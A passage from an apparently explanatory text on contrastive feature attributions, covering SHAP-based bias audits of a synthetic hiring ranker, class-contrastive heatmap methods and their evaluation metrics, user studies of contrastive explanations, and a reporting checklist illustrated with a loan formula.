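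Subtraction caused no such trouble when the analyst compared two classes, because the input and the reference stayed the same and the method was linear in the output. Here the input changes. For two inputs $x$ and $y$ and a shared reference $r$, completeness guarantees only that the totals agree:

$$\sum_i\bigl[\phi_i(x,r)-\phi_i(y,r)\bigr]=f(x)-f(y)=\sum_i\phi_i(x,y)$$

The individual values agree too if the model is additive. Each feature then has its own function $g_i$, its attribution is $g_i(x_i)-g_i(r_i)$, and $g_i(r_i)$ cancels in the subtraction. In a model with interactions, agreement depends on the reference. If the shared reference in the loan example has a steady income, subtraction also gives 0 and 20, because income is the same in every calculation. If the reference is instead the lender's mixed group of past applicants, subtraction gives 7 and 13.

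An applicant who wants to know why someone else scored 20 points more needs the direct comparison, while a lender who wants to know whether income counts for more with some applicants than with others needs the separate attributions. These show that income is worth 20 points to a person with collateral and 10 to a person without it.

*Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) presents SHAP interaction values, which separate each feature's own effect from the effects it has only in combination with another feature. For both loan applicants, income's own effect is 10 points and collateral's is 0. The interaction contributes 20 points for the first applicant and 0 for the second, so it accounts for the entire gap.

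Two searches usually cannot be compared directly. One loan applicant's data can supply the missing values for another because both applicants have the same features. When two searches return different candidates, the candidates in one list do not correspond to those in the other, so the analyst has to place separate attributions side by side. A difference between them may reflect the candidates, the model's rules or both.

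### Five searches for a job candidate

Heuss and colleagues tested this kind of comparison on an invented model that ranks job candidates, which allowed them to decide in advance what it would do wrong. The model adds up scores for experience, skills and grades, each between 0 and 1. Since universities grade differently, it first converts each grade so that the lowest pass becomes 0 and the top grade becomes 1. It then applies two penalties:

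- It multiplies the score by 0.7 if the candidate attended a university that the model disfavours.
- It multiplies the score by 0.1 if the candidate does not meet the job requirements, unless the candidate attended a university that the model favours.

The appendix to the 2024 version of the experiment lists eight candidates, from which a reader can calculate the scores.

| Candidate | Experience | Skills | Converted grade | Sum | Final score |
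|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified 1 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.83 | 2.18 | 2.18 |
| Qualified 2 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.67 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| Qualified 3 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 2.37 | 2.37 |
| German university | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 2.60 | 2.60 |
| Dutch university | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 2.10 | 2.10 |
| Unqualified | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 2.13 | 0.21 |
| Favoured university | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 2.27 | 2.27 |
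| Disfavoured university | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 2.27 | 1.59 |

The last two candidates have identical experience, skills and grades. The one from the favoured university does not meet the job requirements but keeps all 2.27 points, while the one from the disfavoured university meets them and drops to 1.59.

Heuss and colleagues arranged the candidates into five searches:

| Search | Model's order |
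|---|---|
| Average | Qualified 1, Qualified 2, Unqualified |
| Nepotism | Favoured university, Qualified 1, Qualified 2, Unqualified |
| Qualified | Qualified 3, Qualified 1, Qualified 2 |
| International | German university, Qualified 3, Dutch university, Unqualified |
| Negative bias | Qualified 1, Qualified 2, Disfavoured university, Unqualified |

In the negative-bias search, the penalty moves the best candidate from first place to third.

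They then ran RankingSHAP with Kendall's tau as the objective and 100 randomly generated candidates as background data. In the average search, job requirements had the highest attribution and university had a smaller positive one. The attribution for requirements was about zero in the qualified search, where every candidate met them, and low in the nepotism search. University had a higher attribution in the nepotism, international and negative-bias searches than in the average search. Pointwise SHAP still gave requirements a high attribution in the qualified search.

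### The same low value for different reasons

A smaller calculation, which a reader can check by hand, shows where these changes come from. Every candidate's experience, skills and grade stay present, and only job requirements and university can be absent. The reference values are an ordinary US university and job requirements that are met. The objective is again Kendall's tau.

In the nepotism search, there are four cases to consider:

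- If both features are absent, the unqualified candidate moves above Qualified 2. One of the six pairs changes, so tau is 0.67.
- If only the university is present, the order is the same as when both are absent, and tau is again 0.67.
- If only the requirements are present, the candidate from the favoured university loses the exemption and falls from first place to third. Two pairs change, and tau is 0.33.
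- If both are present, the order is the model's own and tau is 1.

Requirements therefore change tau by −0.33 when added first and by +0.33 when added last, so their Shapley value is 0. University changes tau by 0 when added first and by +0.67 when added last, so its Shapley value is 0.33. The next table gives the results for all five searches and includes an unbiased model, which uses the university only to convert grades and penalises everyone who does not meet the requirements.

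| Search | Biased: requirements | Biased: university | Unbiased: requirements | Unbiased: university |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.67 | 0 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Nepotism | 0 | 0.33 | 1 | 0 |
| Qualified | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| International | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 | 1 |
| Negative bias | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0 |

These values differ from those in the full experiment, which masks all five features and draws replacement universities with different grading scales, so university had a small positive value there even in the average search. The main changes between searches go in the same direction in both cases.

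For the biased model, requirements have a value of 0 in both the qualified and the nepotism search. In the qualified search, everyone meets the requirement, so it cannot affect the order, and the 0 is no sign of bias. In the nepotism search, the value is 0 because two effects cancel: the requirement keeps the unqualified candidate at the bottom, but the exemption stops it from putting the candidate from the favoured university below both qualified candidates.

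Comparing the requirement values with the average search would flag both cases without distinguishing them. The university value helps tell them apart, since it is 0 in one and 0.33 in the other. But a high university value is not evidence of bias. The highest value, 1, is for the international search, where interpreting the grades requires the university because a grade of 1 is the top grade in Germany and the lowest pass in the United States. An auditor who investigated searches from the highest university value to the lowest would start with the international search, where the model uses the feature properly.

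To find the cause, the auditor has to look at the individual candidates, so Heuss computes a separate attribution for each candidate's exposure. In the negative-bias search, these attributions show that the third-placed candidate is the one who loses exposure because of the university. In the qualified search, they show that the third candidate gains exposure from grades but loses it because of weak skills. A recruiter who cares more about grades could then invite this candidate anyway.

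The thesis uses a revised version of the experiment, with milder penalties of 0.9 and 0.25 and changes to some candidates. The candidate from the disfavoured university now has 2.37 points before the penalty and 2.13 after it, and again drops from first place to third. An appendix table lists this candidate first, where they would rank without the bias, but the text and the scoring rule both support third place.

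### Comparing two models on the same search

Heuss and colleagues also ran the unbiased model on all five searches and suggest that such comparisons could help a developer choose between models that perform equally well. Comparing the models on the same search avoids the difficulty with the candidates. In the small calculation above, the two models have identical values in the average, qualified and international searches and differ only in the two that involve a favoured or disfavoured university. The high university value in the international search no longer looks suspicious, because the unbiased model has it too.

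Even this comparison requires care, because Kendall's tau is calculated relative to each model's own order. In the negative-bias search, requirements have a value of 0.50 in the biased model and 0.33 in the unbiased one, although both models apply the same penalty to the only candidate who fails them. The values differ because the biased model places the disfavoured candidate so low that the requirements decide the order of two pairs of candidates instead of one.

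The length of the list has a similar effect. In the unbiased model, requirements have a value of 0.67 in the average search and 0.33 in the negative-bias search, although in both they only keep the unqualified candidate below Qualified 2. The value halves because the first list has three pairs and the second has six.

### When nobody knows the bias in advance

The experiment shows that comparing searches can reveal a bias, but the conditions were favourable. The researchers wrote the biased rules themselves, knew which feature to watch and built a separate search for each effect. They also had an unbiased average search to compare with. Someone auditing a real system would first have to find such a search, and might pick one that was already biased.

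The thesis acknowledges that the setting is artificial, the number of searches is small and the expected importance of each feature is subjective. The results for the rival methods also changed with the revision. A greedy method that selects up to two features per search missed the negative bias in the 2024 version but found it in the later one. With so few candidates, small changes to their scores can change which methods appear to work.

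In *An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search*, Behzad, Devic and colleagues took on the harder problem of auditing a working system from outside. They collected its rankings for a wide range of occupations, inferred the gender and race of the people listed, and looked for bias. This method uses outcomes across many searches and needs no attributions, whereas RankingSHAP has to run the model on altered candidates, which outsiders usually cannot do. A developer with that access could use an audit of outcomes to choose which searches to explain.

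### Plotting one feature over many queries

An analyst cannot read thousands of attributions one by one, so Lundberg and colleagues plot those for a whole dataset together. Their software computes exact Shapley values for models built from decision trees, which removes sampling error from the comparison. For a dataset of 10,745 visits by kidney patients, they estimate that a general-purpose method would have needed almost two days of processor time to approximate the values.

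A summary plot, or beeswarm, has a row for each feature and, in each row, a dot for each person. The dot's horizontal position shows the feature's attribution for that person. Lundberg and colleagues made such a plot for a model that predicts the risk of death, trained on 14,407 people in a US health survey. Many medical measurements had attributions near zero for most people and high attributions for a few, so they ranked low on average but were extremely important for those few. These rare effects always raised the predicted risk, since an abnormal test result can indicate an early death but no result indicates an exceptionally long life.

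Another chart, the dependence plot, shows a single feature's value on the horizontal axis and its attribution on the vertical axis. If the model were additive and the background data fixed, everyone with the same feature value would have the same attribution, so vertical spread is a sign of interactions. In the loan example, applicants with a steady income would form two clusters, at 20 for those with collateral and at 10 for those without. In the mortality model, a systolic blood pressure of 180 raised the predicted risk more for younger people than for older people.

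The same approach can compare queries over time. Lundberg and colleagues trained a model on one year of data to predict how long hospital procedures would take, then simulated three years of use. For each procedure, they attributed the model's error, rather than its prediction, to the features, so a positive value means that a feature made the prediction worse. Two-thirds of the way through the data, they deliberately swapped the labels of two operating rooms. The swap was not visible in the model's overall error, but the attribution for one of the rooms changed abruptly.

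The plots also revealed two problems that nobody had introduced on purpose. A spike for general anaesthesia came from a temporary fault in the hospital's electronic records, which called for correcting the data. A slow rise for atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder, came from changes in technology and staffing that had altered how long its treatment took, which called for updating the model. As with the job searches, the attributions showed which features to investigate, but the researchers needed other information to find the causes.

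### What average absolute values hide

Software often condenses these plots into a bar chart. For each feature, it takes the absolute value of every attribution in the dataset, averages the results and ranks the features by that average:

$$I_i=\frac1N\sum_{q=1}^{N}\bigl|\phi_i^{(q)}\bigr|$$

Here $\phi_i^{(q)}$ is the value of feature $i$ for query $q$. The average discards the sign and does not separate how strong an effect is from how common it is. A feature with a value of 10 points for one person in twenty and 0 for the rest has the same average as a feature with a value of 0.5 points for everyone.

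Averaging also removes the differences between queries that exposed the bias in the hiring model. Over the five searches in the small calculation, the biased model's attributions average 0.30 for requirements and 0.37 for university. More than half of the total for university comes from the international search, where its use is legitimate. Someone who saw only these averages could not tell that the model had treated candidates unfairly in two other searches.

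An average for a group may not apply to a particular pair in it. In the computer science department ranking of Pliatsika and colleagues, systems research contributes most, on average, to the rank of departments in the top 20%. It explains why Georgia Tech, in fifth place, is ahead of Stanford, which publishes more in the other three areas. But Stanford is one place ahead of the University of Michigan, even though Michigan is stronger in systems.

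*Summarize with Caution* compares the usual average with three other summaries. The range is the difference between a feature's highest and lowest attributions, so a single extreme case can make it large. The typical range runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile and identifies features that matter to a sizeable group. The last summary is the share of people for whom a feature has one of the three largest attributions in absolute value.

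For a model that predicts whether an adult earns at least $50,000 a year, the summaries ranked some features very differently. Capital loss ranked eighth by average but second by range, because a few people had unusually large losses. Capital gain had a higher average than weekly working hours (0.73 versus 0.43), but it was among the top three features for only 20% of people, compared with 34% for working hours. In a model of mortality, red and white blood cell counts both had a large range, but only the white cell count had a large typical range, so outliers may explain the red cell count's large range.

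The researchers interviewed ten developers who used interpretability tools. All ten relied on the usual averages in some part of their work, although they knew some of the drawbacks. Seven then examined a model, first with the averages alone and then with all four summaries. Five looked for features that ranked differently across the summaries, either to learn more about the model or to begin debugging it. One traced the high average for capital gain to outliers. Another noticed patients with an implausibly low diastolic blood pressure, below 20, which suggested missing or mistyped data.

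Most participants became less sure of their first description of the model. The researchers had hoped for this, because the averages had led people to focus on a handful of features. But the study did not measure whether the new descriptions were more accurate, and everyone saw the averages first, so some of their doubts may have come from looking at the model for longer. The first set of charts had already included the same information, in full plots for every feature, but participants found it easier to take in as a ranking. Their main objection to the extra summaries was the time needed to compare them, and one said that people in industry who are short of time might just not look.

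## Checking and reporting a contrast

An image classifier's heatmaps for "wolf" and "husky" can highlight the same patch of a picture. Both may look sensible because the patch contains the animal, but neither explains why the classifier chose one class over the other. Before relying on a contrast, an analyst should therefore check that it depends on the classes compared and that the features it highlights affect the choice between them.

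### Changing the class

Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *CASE*, test whether heatmaps depend on the class. For each picture, they compute one heatmap for the network's most likely class and another for the second most likely, and keep the top 5% of pixels in each. If $T_1$ and $T_2$ are the two sets of $k$ pixels, the overlap is

$$F=\frac{|T_1\cap T_2|}{k}$$

A method passes for a given network if a statistical test shows that the median overlap is below 50%. Williamson and colleagues sampled 1,000 pictures for each network and kept those it classified correctly. They tested Grad-CAM, four of its variants and their own method, CASE. The table gives the results for ImageNet.

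| Method | ConvNeXt | DenseNet | ResNet | VGG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Fail | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Ablation-CAM | Fail | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| LayerCAM | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Grad-CAM++ | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Score-CAM | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| CASE | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |

Every method passed on DenseNet when the heatmaps came from the original layer, where fewer than 20 channels were active for a typical class. When the heatmaps came from a later layer, where nearly all channels were active, only CASE and Score-CAM passed.

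CASE starts from the gradient of the target class, $t$, and removes the part that points in the same direction as $r$, the average gradient of the three classes that the network most often confuses with the target. What remains is

$$t-\frac{t\cdot r}{r\cdot r}\,r$$

where a dot means multiplying two gradients entry by entry and adding up the results.

It is not surprising that CASE passes, since this step is meant to reduce overlap. CASE also differs from attributing the margin, because it subtracts a varying multiple of the other class's gradient. Suppose the gradients for fur, ears and snow are (4, 1, 3) for wolf and (4, 2, 1) for husky, the only rival. The multiple is then 1, and CASE gives (0, −1, 2), the same as for the margin. If we add the same function to both class scores and it raises each snow gradient by 10, the model's probabilities and the margin don't change, but CASE now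 gives (−0.57, −1.28, 0.44).

Low overlap is weak evidence that a heatmap is right, because two random heatmaps would share only about 5% of their top pixels and pass the test. An attribution of the margin also passes automatically if the analyst swaps fact and foil, because the signs reverse and no pixel can support both classes. Keeping the fact and changing the foil is a stricter test, but high overlap may still be correct. In the earlier example, snow is the strongest evidence for wolf against both husky and fox, so it should rank first both times. The test works best with foils that the analyst expects the model to rule out on different evidence.

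### Deleting the highlighted features

Deletion tests check whether the highlighted features matter to the model. Williamson and colleagues blanked out the top 5% of pixels and measured how far the network's confidence in the correct class fell. CASE did about as well as the other methods on DenseNet and ResNet. On VGG, confidence fell less with CASE (0.132) than with Score-CAM (0.147) or LayerCAM (0.154). The researchers suggest that removing evidence shared by several classes can lower confidence more than removing the evidence that distinguishes them.

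Confidence in a single class can be the wrong quantity for judging a contrast. Suppose a network gives wolf a probability of 0.60, husky 0.30 and fox 0.10, and blanking out a region changes these to 0.30, 0.15 and 0.55. Confidence in wolf has halved, but wolf is still twice as likely as husky. The region therefore helps to rule out a fox but is irrelevant to the question "why a wolf rather than a husky?"

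A test for that question records the margin before and after deletion, as Visser and colleagues did for 202 pairs of classes. Deleting features with positive values should lower the margin, and deleting those with negative values should raise it. Recording the two logits separately also helps, since the margin can shrink because the fact's logit falls or because the foil's rises.

Sarpong and Commey point out that deletion can also mislead, because a model never trained on blanked-out pictures may respond to their strangeness rather than to the missing evidence. An analyst can repeat the test with blurring or another replacement to see whether the ranking of features changes.

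### Matching the metric to the question

In *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026) argue that most tests of heatmaps ignore what the user wanted to know. They classify questions by reference frame and by granularity, or level of detail. The reference frame is contrastive if the question names an alternative and pointwise if it doesn't. The granularity can be a single class, such as sports car, or a group, such as all cars. Existing metrics cover pointwise questions about a single class, such as "Why a sports car?", and they propose metrics for four other questions.

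| Question | Metric | What it measures as highlighted pixels disappear |
|---|---|---|
| Why a sports car rather than a convertible? | CCS | Gap between the two classes' probabilities |
| Why a sports car rather than another car? | CGC | Fall for sports car and average rise for other cars |
| Why a car? | PGS | Average fall for all types of car |
| Why a car rather than a truck? | CGS | Average fall for cars and average rise for trucks |

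Each metric blackens between 10% and 90% of the picture, starting with the most highlighted pixels, and summarises the results as the area under a curve (AUC). For CCS, the heatmap shows what favours class $B$ over class $A$, so $A$ should pull ahead as the pixels disappear:

$$\mathrm{CCS}=\mathrm{AUC}_\alpha\bigl[f_A(x_\alpha)-f_B(x_\alpha)\bigr]$$

Here $x_\alpha$ is the picture with a fraction $\alpha$ of its pixels blackened, and $f_A$ and $f_B$ are probabilities. The formula does not subtract the gap between $f_A$ and $f_B$ in the original picture. That gap is positive in the experiments because $A$ is the network's top class, so even a poor heatmap could get a positive score. CCS can rank methods on the same pictures, but a single score is as hard to interpret as a single attribution value.

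Elisha and colleagues tested ten combinations of method and network type on three datasets. The table shows results for a ResNet-50 network on ImageNet. It includes two older metrics: deletion, which tracks only the fact's probability, and CDROP, which attempts to measure contrast.

| Method | CCS (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | CDROP (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterated Integrated Attributions | 25.07 | 11.41 | 7.85 |
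| Grad-CAM | 22.64 | 14.73 | 8.15 |
| Score-CAM | 22.10 | 14.59 | 8.40 |
| SHAP | 15.91 | 20.29 | 5.63 |
| Integrated Gradients | 13.48 | 18.45 | 7.54 |

SHAP does better than Integrated Gradients on CCS but worse on the other two metrics. Iterated Integrated Attributions, which combines gradients from several layers, ranks first on CCS and deletion but third on CDROP. The researchers take this as a sign that CDROP is flawed. But some of them also developed Iterated Integrated Attributions, and a more cautious conclusion is that the best method depends on the metric. Sarpong and Commey cite similar evidence from earlier work, where the method ranked highest on one metric was often ranked lowest on another.

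Elisha and colleagues also conclude that groups are easier to explain than classes, because scores are higher on PGS and CGS than on CCS and CGC. This does not follow, since the metrics have different scales. As printed, PGS averages over at least five classes whose probabilities sum to at most 1, so it could not exceed 20 on a percentage scale, yet the reported scores reach 46.6.

A further problem is that they contrast a class with a group by subtracting the sum of the other classes' scores from the target's score. With a sports car as the target and nine other types of car as the group, a function added to every logit would be counted once and subtracted nine times. Subtracting the average of the nine logits instead would cancel the function.

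The researchers adapted each heatmap method to the question before scoring it, so the comparison shows which adapted method did best, but not how much better a contrastive heatmap is than an ordinary one.

### When a shared flaw cancels

A contrast can pass every check and still hide a serious fault in the model. Suppose a classifier sorts chest X-rays into pneumonia, tuberculosis and healthy. One hospital prints a label on its X-rays, and because that hospital treats the sickest patients, the model has learned to add 5 to both disease logits whenever it detects the label. If a doctor asks why the model predicted pneumonia rather than tuberculosis, the label gets a value of 0. This answers the question correctly, but the doctor does not learn that the model relies on the label.

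Showing the attributions for both classes beside the contrast would reveal both values of 5. Adding a second foil is safer, because single-logit attributions can change without any change in the model's predictions. Against "healthy", the label gets 5, and this value does not depend on any term that all three logits share.

A high value for a printed mark does not prove that the model uses it either. In experiments with watermarked pictures, *Feature salience* (2026) found that attributions depended more on how much a feature stood out than on whether it helped with the task. When the researchers inverted the colours, most methods gave the watermarks less importance instead of more. The analyst should therefore remove the mark and check whether the margin between pneumonia and healthy changes.

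### Choosing a flattering foil

A company that wants its model to look fair can search for a comparison that hides its unfairness. For Jacovi and colleagues' profession classifier, an explanation that contrasted paralegals only with composers would be accurate but would hide the model's reliance on names and pronouns. Similarly, a lender could compare a rejected applicant with whichever reference group made an awkward feature disappear from the explanation.

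A fixed rule for choosing the foil, set before anyone sees the attributions, makes this harder. Elisha and colleagues always use the most likely other class from the same group, and Williamson and colleagues use the classes that the network most often confuses with the target. But Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, object that the model's closest alternative need not be the one a person had in mind. An auditor could ask for contrasts with both the model's alternative and the person's, along with any foil that there is particular reason to suspect of bias.

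### Subtracting unreliable attributions

Subtracting one attribution from another removes an error only if both contain the same error. If the wolf heatmap overstates a region by 2 and the husky heatmap understates it by 1, the contrast is wrong by 3.

In *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele built a test in which some attributions are certain to be wrong. They arranged four pictures in a grid and altered the network so that only one could affect the output being explained. Another picture showed the same class, so a method that highlights the class wherever it appears would highlight both. Grad-CAM highlighted both because it averages gradients over the whole grid. Methods that use the gradient at each point made almost no such errors, since the gradient is zero wherever a picture has no influence.

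A contrastive Grad-CAM that averages the gradient of the margin in the same way would probably repeat the mistake, so it makes sense to test the underlying method before using it for a contrast. Another basic check is to replace the network's learned weights with random ones. If the heatmap stays much the same, it depends little on what the network has learned.

Even a faithful contrast does not predict what will happen when a feature changes. The margin is a model output, so the impossibility theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues applies to it. If snow has an attribution of +2 for wolf rather than husky, more snow could still make husky more likely. To find out, the analyst has to add snow to the picture and run the model.

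### Tests with people

These checks don't measure whether contrasts help the people who read them. In Yin and Neubig's study, contrastive attributions raised people's accuracy at predicting a language model's choices by only about 1.5 percentage points over ordinary ones. A larger experiment by Buçinca and colleagues instead tested whether explanations help people make better decisions later on their own.

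The 628 participants chose the best of seven exercises for fictional people, such as a retired woman who wants to build muscle and become more flexible. They answered five questions alone, 14 with advice from a simulated AI that was right 71.4% of the time, and five more alone. The ordinary explanation listed all the reasons for the AI's suggestion. The contrastive one named an exercise that "many people" would choose and explained only how the AI's suggestion differed from it, for example that pilates does more for flexibility than resistance training.

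The calculation behind the contrast closely resembles an attribution. An additive formula scores each exercise on factors such as intensity and goals. For each factor, the researchers subtracted the foil's points from those of the AI's choice. A language model then turned the factors that differed into prose, so participants saw no numbers. In the table, the results for the last five questions are adjusted for how well people did on the first five.

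| Explanation | Correct on the last five questions | Followed the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 32% | – |
| Ordinary | 39% | 58% |
| Contrastive, foil predicted from other people's choices | 47% | 58% |
| Contrastive, random foil | 41% | 54% |
| Contrastive, participant's own first choice as foil | 43% | 59% |

People learned significantly more from the predicted foil than from the ordinary explanation (p = 0.02). Its six-point advantage over the random foil was not significant (p = 0.09). While people had the AI's advice, they were about equally accurate with either kind of explanation, at 56% and 58%, and contrasts did not help them notice the AI's mistakes. One reason may be that the foil was even worse than the AI's suggestion in those cases.

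The contrast also included information about a common mistake, which the ordinary explanation did not, so some of the benefit may have come from that extra information. The comparison with the no-AI group may also overstate the benefit of the explanations, because the researchers excluded very inaccurate participants only from the groups that had an AI. Participants answered the last five questions immediately afterward, so the study does not show whether the improvement lasted.

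People do not always prefer contrastive explanations. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) analysed answers from 104 people about a pancake-making robot and a rescue drone, whose software chooses actions from explicit goals and plans. Participants preferred contrastive explanations in two of six scenarios and full explanations in two others, and they rated the quality of both kinds about equally.

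People trusted the systems more with contrastive explanations than with full ones. On a five-point scale, median trust with contrastive explanations was 3.5 for the robot and 3.67 for the drone, compared with 3.0 and 3.17 with full explanations. But people who received no explanation were in between, at 3.33 and 3.5, and did not differ significantly from either group. The researchers measured what people believed about the systems, not whether those beliefs were right, so the extra trust may not have been deserved.

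Contrasts can also help people compare two texts. *Explaining with Contrastive Phrasal Highlighting* (Briakou, Goyal and Carpuat, 2023) highlights pairs of phrases that explain why a translation differs in meaning from the original. On the English side, these highlights scored 62 out of 100 for agreement with human markings, compared with 41 for both LIME and SHAP and 43 for random highlights. Crowd workers found small differences in meaning more reliably with the phrase highlights than without any. The workers were not tested with LIME or SHAP highlights, so it is unclear how much of the benefit came from the contrast.

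A good study would compare contrastive explanations with ordinary heatmaps as well as with no explanation, because ordinary heatmaps can also help people. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), heatmaps raised the accuracy of people's predictions about a classifier from 55.1% to 60.7%. The study would also include a placebo, such as heatmaps unrelated to the classifier's reasoning. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes an experiment in which such heatmaps made people worse at predicting the classifier's decisions.

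### What to report

Sarpong and Commey's checklist has ten items for anyone who publishes an attribution. A foil fits under the first item, where authors identify the model and the output being explained, though none of the items mentions one.

One of their own examples shows why the foil matters. It explains a credit model's predicted probability of default using 1,000 training records as the reference. The attribution therefore explains how an applicant differs from a typical borrower, which may not be why the lender refused the loan. They also state that there is no sampling error because the software computes Shapley values exactly. But the values are exact only for those 1,000 records, and another 1,000 would give slightly different ones.

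The loan formula $f(a,b)=10a+20ab$ illustrates the difference between a poor report and a good one. An applicant with a steady income but no collateral scores 10 and is refused because the lender requires 25. A poor report might read: "SHAP analysis found that steady income was the most important factor (10). Collateral had no effect (0)." Both numbers are correct when the applicant is compared with someone who has neither feature. But they don't explain the refusal, and the applicant might conclude that offering collateral would be pointless.

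| Reference | Income | Collateral | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant with neither | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Lender's past applicants | 9 | −2 | 7 |
| Applicant with both | 0 | −20 | −20 |

The bottom row fits the question best because only applicants with both features pass. The next table applies the checklist to the poor explanation and to a better one based on that row.

| Item | Poor report | Better report |
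|---|---|---|
| 1. Model and output | "Our AI system" | Scoring formula and version; score in points; why refused rather than approved, which takes 25 points |
| 2. Features and display | Two bars without units | Income and collateral, each yes or no; points with their signs |
| 3. Reference | Missing | An applicant with both features, the only kind who passes |
| 4. Meaning of "absent" | Missing | The feature takes the reference's value |
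| 5. Orders or path | "SHAP" | Average over both orders of the two features |
| 6. Guarantees | "Mathematically fair" | Values sum to −20, the applicant's 10 points minus the reference's 30 |
| 7. Approximation | Missing | Exact calculation with one reference, so no sampling error |
| 8. Sanity check | Missing | Changing the 20 in the formula to 8 changes collateral's value to −8 |
| 9. Faithfulness and stability | Missing | Adding collateral raises the score to 30; collateral is also the only negative value against past applicants |
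| 10. Known pitfalls | Missing | Income gets 0 because both applicants have it, but nobody passes without it |

The table is for an auditor. The letter to the applicant can be much shorter: "You scored 10 points and needed 25. You scored 20 points less than an applicant with both a steady income and collateral, entirely because you offered no collateral. With collateral and your present income, you would have scored 30." The letter's last sentence comes from rerunning the model, not from the attribution.
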